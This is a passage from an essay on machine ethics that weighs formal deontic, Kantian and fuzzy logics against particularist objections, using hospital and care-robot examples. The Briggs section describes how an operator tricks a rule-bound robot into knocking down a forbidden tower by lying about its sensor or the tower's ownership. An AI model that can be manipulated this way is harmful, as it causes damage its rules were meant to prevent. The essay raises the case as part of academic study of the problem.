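Critics reply that people need principles to predict one another and cooperate. Dancy answers that we can rely on people by and large "to do what is right in the circumstances" (quoted in *Ethics without Principles*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). That is reasonable for people, because we largely share their upbringing and reactions. A hospital has no similar reason to trust a new robot, so it has more need for rules it can inspect.

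### A single rule about soda cans

Even if all these philosophers are wrong and the right code is short and complete, a machine may be unable to follow it. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs imagines a robot with one rule, which forbids it to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator.

The robot refuses to knock down the red tower of cans, which belongs to someone else. The operator then tells it to turn towards the tower and go straight, and it drives into the cans, because nothing in its program connects going straight with knocking down a tower. A programmer can add that connection, but would also have to cover cases where the red tower is hidden behind another one or a neighbouring tower topples into it, and many more if the robot can also throw or repaint things. Even if the programmer included every relevant inference, the robot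 might spend all its time working through them. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of finding the consequences that matter without checking all the others.

The operator can also lie. Briggs takes the robot through three designs:

- The first believes whatever the operator says. He tells it that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, and it knocks the tower down.
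- The second trusts its sensors over the operator. He tells it that the owner has just given him the tower, and it knocks the tower down.
- The third stops believing the operator once he has given an unethical order. He can no longer trick it, but neither can an honest user who merely forgot which tower was which.

Briggs concludes that the robot needs to work out what people believe and intend. It could ask whether the operator knows the rule, realises what the order will do, and still wants it done, but it would then have to judge whether the answers are honest.

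Briggs sees no obstacle in principle to solving these problems, and language models now supply much of the everyday knowledge that his programmer would have had to write by hand. But whether the robot complies then depends on both the rule and the model's predictions about towers and people.

Moral words like "harm" are also hard to formalize. "Do not harm" forbids surgery unless somebody adds an exception for patients who consent, and that exception needs a test for consent. A patient hasn't consented in the sense that matters if she signed a form in a language she can't read, or if her family pressed her into signing. The programmer can add conditions about understanding and pressure, but these take as much judgement to apply as "harm" did. Or the programmer can check only for a signature, which is easy but will sometimes permit what the rule was meant to prevent.

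### Extending the rules case by case

Defenders of formal rules can reply that a rule doesn't need a complete list of exceptions. Hart gives the example of a promise to visit a friend, which you may break if someone dangerously ill needs you. He argues that there is still a rule about keeping promises, because "a rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule". Defeasible logic is designed for such rules.

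Jahn and colleagues consider an exhaustive set of rules for a therapy assistant infeasible, so GRACE extends its rules case by case, learning from an adviser's objections. It is unclear whether this approach answers the particularist claim that general rules cannot capture moral norms or concedes it.

Suppose a hospital starts with a rule that patients' data is private, and adds an exception after every justified complaint. After a year, the rules give the right verdict in every past case. That proves little, because a programmer could get the same result by writing a separate rule for each case. The rules are an answer to particularism only if they also give the right verdicts in cases their writers did not consider.

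The hospital can measure how often advisers overturn its rules' verdicts. If the rate falls from one in a hundred in the first year to one in ten thousand in the fifth, the rules capture the norm well enough for practical purposes. If it stays at one in a hundred however many exceptions the hospital adds, the particularist is right that rules cannot capture the norm on that ward.

The method relies heavily on the adviser's moral knowledge. She recognises that a verdict is wrong before any rule implies that it is. She also has to choose which description of an act the new rule will apply to, since, as Jahn and colleagues point out, the same movement can be moving a finger, pulling a trigger or committing murder. The machine could not have made these judgements itself, but it can reuse them in similar cases.

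Another reply is that deontic logic is meant for reasoning about moral content, not supplying it. A nurse needs arithmetic to calculate a dose, but she has to weigh the patient first. Likewise, once somebody has decided what the rules are and what counts as harm, a logic can show that two rules conflict or that a new exception cancels a prohibition. The arguments of Hart, McDowell and Dancy count against a machine that relies only on a code of rules, but they give no reason to reject this use of logic.

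Some areas of life already run on written rules. Legislators write traffic and data protection law so that strangers can apply it, although even trained coders translate statutes differently and courts must settle hard cases. In such areas, designers can set a rule by convention, like the rule about which side of the road to drive on. For instance, a robot might have to stay two metres from every bed unless a nurse calls it. There is no moral reason to choose exactly two metres, but a fixed distance lets everyone on the ward know what to expect.

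### A logic for Kant's universal law

One way to avoid listing exceptions is to formalise a procedure for testing acts. Immanuel Kant held that you should act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will as a universal law. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, turns this into a logic. A maxim has the form "I will do this act for this purpose", and the test has three steps:

1. The agent wills that everyone who has the purpose does the act.
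2. She also wills to act on her own maxim in that world.
3. If the two together imply a contradiction, the maxim is impermissible.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant meant. On a purely logical reading, false promises fail the test because the practice of promising would die out, but murder passes because we can easily conceive of a world full of murderers. Olson adopts a practical reading, on which a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose. He works through three maxims:

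| Maxim | Facts the programmer supplies | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Make a false promise to get travel money | Someone else wants travel money. Promises bring money only if people believe them. People believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. | The promise does and doesn't bring the money |
| Murder a rival to get a job and keep it | Someone else wants the job ahead of the agent. Murder secures a job only if nobody murders the murderer. | The murder does and doesn't secure the job |
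| Never help anyone, to have time for leisure | Everyone wants leisure. Nobody can stay alive without help. | The agent is and isn't alive |

Olson's logic can distinguish a company that cuts pollution out of duty from one that does so for publicity. This is a gain over most deontic logics, which evaluate acts without their purposes. It also separates strict duties from looser ones. The first two contradictions concern the agent's own purpose and yield strict duties never to do the act. The third concerns something the agent needs in order to have any purpose, and yields a looser duty to help some people at some times.

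However, few Kantians would recognise the derived formula as the duty to help. Under this formula, helping someone in order to have leisure is obligatory, because Olson defines an act as obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible.

The test's results depend mostly on the facts in the table, none of which is a moral rule, and some of these facts are too strong. If people believe promises only when nobody makes false ones, a single false promise means that nobody believes any promise. An honest promise to repay would then fail the test too, because it couldn't bring in the money. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional lies and that "all" and "some" can't express this. He plans to add quantifiers such as "most".

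A more serious problem affects the case meant to show the logic's advantage. Olson contrasts a murderer who cuts Jan with a surgeon who cuts her, with her consent, to save her life. He argues informally that the surgeon's maxim is permissible, but his method of universalising turns "I will cut Jan to save her life" into "everyone who wants to save someone's life cuts that person". If the background facts include that Jan's brother wants to save her and does not cut her, the universal law still implies that he does. Under the rules of the logic, the surgeon then wills both that the brother cuts Jan and that he doesn't, so the surgeon's maxim is impermissible.

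To avoid this, the reasoner would have to drop the facts that would change under the universal law, such as what the brother does, and keep the rest, such as how wounds heal. Olson's logic has no step for this. Deciding what else would be different if everyone acted on a maxim is another instance of the frame problem.

A person must also supply the maxim. Olson points out that a murder described as destroying a collection of cells may pass the test, and that choosing the right description probably takes moral judgement. He concludes that the logic reduces the need for people to encode their moral intuitions but may not remove it. When a maxim can't be proved permissible, the logic treats it as impermissible, much as Bringsjord and colleagues' robot does not act without a proof. This default is cautious, but it would also prevent the surgeon from acting.

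### Norms in degrees

Assadi and Inverardi keep the rules but let the words in them apply to a degree. In fuzzy logic, a sentence can have any truth value from 0 to 1. Before opening the curtains on an undressed user, their care robot checks in four steps whether she is highly distressed:

1. It converts the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature into degrees of categories such as "young" or "high". A 25-year-old is young to degree 1, and a 30-year-old to degree 0.5.
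2. It looks up each combination of categories in a table, which assigns low (0.2), medium (0.5) or high (0.8) distress.
3. It weights each entry by the smallest of the four degrees.
4. It takes the weighted average, and counts the user as highly distressed if the result exceeds 0.6.

This captures the fact that distress has no natural boundary, so a slightly faster pulse raises the estimate only slightly. But the robot has to either open the curtains or leave them closed, so there is still a sharp cutoff at 0.6. Assadi and Inverardi justify this cutoff by claiming that high distress dominates above it, which isn't always true by their own formula. They interpret a result of 0.635 as high distress, but if only medium and high entries contribute, that average is 55% medium and 45% high.

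People must supply the curves, the garment scores, both thresholds and the table, which needs an entry for each of 81 combinations. Small mistakes in this work have moral effects. For example, the printed program for deciding whether the user is dressed counts identical scores only once. If she gives tops and bottoms 0.5 each, a shirt and trousers total 0.5 instead of 1.0. That is below her threshold of 0.8, so the program classifies her as undressed.

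Degrees help with words that apply more or less along a known scale, but open texture also concerns cases that nobody anticipated. For example, a user wrapped in a blanket from neck to foot would presumably fall under "others", along with socks and hats, and score 0.1.

The degrees don't settle the moral question either. Assadi and Inverardi describe the robot as balancing privacy against the user's wishes and health, but the robot reduces "dressed" to yes or no before the final step, so it treats someone just below the clothing threshold exactly like someone who is naked. High distress outranks privacy because a person wrote the clauses in that order.

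### Acts beyond duty, duties to someone, and degrees of wrongness

Even a well-chosen rule can lose part of its meaning when a programmer writes it using only the operators O (obligatory), P (permitted) and F (forbidden). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other notions that belong to deontic logic, including acts beyond the call of duty, the least one can do, and claims that one person has against another.

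Suppose a nurse must stay until her replacement arrives, and she stays an extra hour to sit with a frightened patient. SDL classes the extra hour as optional, just as it does her choice of pen. The encyclopedia notes that logicians have regularly confused what is optional with what is morally indifferent. Hansson's ranking of worlds is worse, because it makes the extra hour obligatory if the best worlds are those where she stays. A scheduling program built on this logic would treat her kindness as a duty.

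A richer logic must separate acceptable worlds from unacceptable ones and also rank the acceptable ones. The least the nurse can do is what she does in the lowest-ranked acceptable worlds, which here is to wait for her replacement. The extra hour goes beyond duty because it is acceptable and ranks higher. Paul McNamara, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, has developed logics of this type.

O also leaves out the person to whom a duty is owed. If I promise Jones that I will visit his mother, I owe the visit to Jones, even though his mother benefits. He can release me from the promise, but a stranger can't. A logic can represent this by attaching two names to the operator, one for the person who has the duty and one for the person who has the claim. It also needs a rule for powers, such as the power to waive a claim. For example, a competent patient's consent makes it permissible to operate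 on her, but her neighbour's consent does not.

The permission operator P doesn't distinguish between permissions that protect someone from interference and those that don't. If a robot's only rule is that a patient may walk in the garden, it could park across the path without breaking that rule. Sileno and Zurek suggest treating a protected liberty as a prohibition on others' interference.

Finally, F applies equally to taking a pen from the ward and to withholding pain relief. Sileno and Zurek treat compliance with a norm as all-or-nothing and the promotion of values as a matter of degree, so on their account the difference in seriousness would come from the values at stake. They add that hard constraints can rule out valuable acts, as when a ban on entering a room prevents a rescue, so someone has to keep reviewing the constraints. Hansson's ranking and Engesser and Ciabattoni's weights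 can both represent one violation as worse than another, but the hospital still has to decide how much worse withholding pain relief is than taking a pen.
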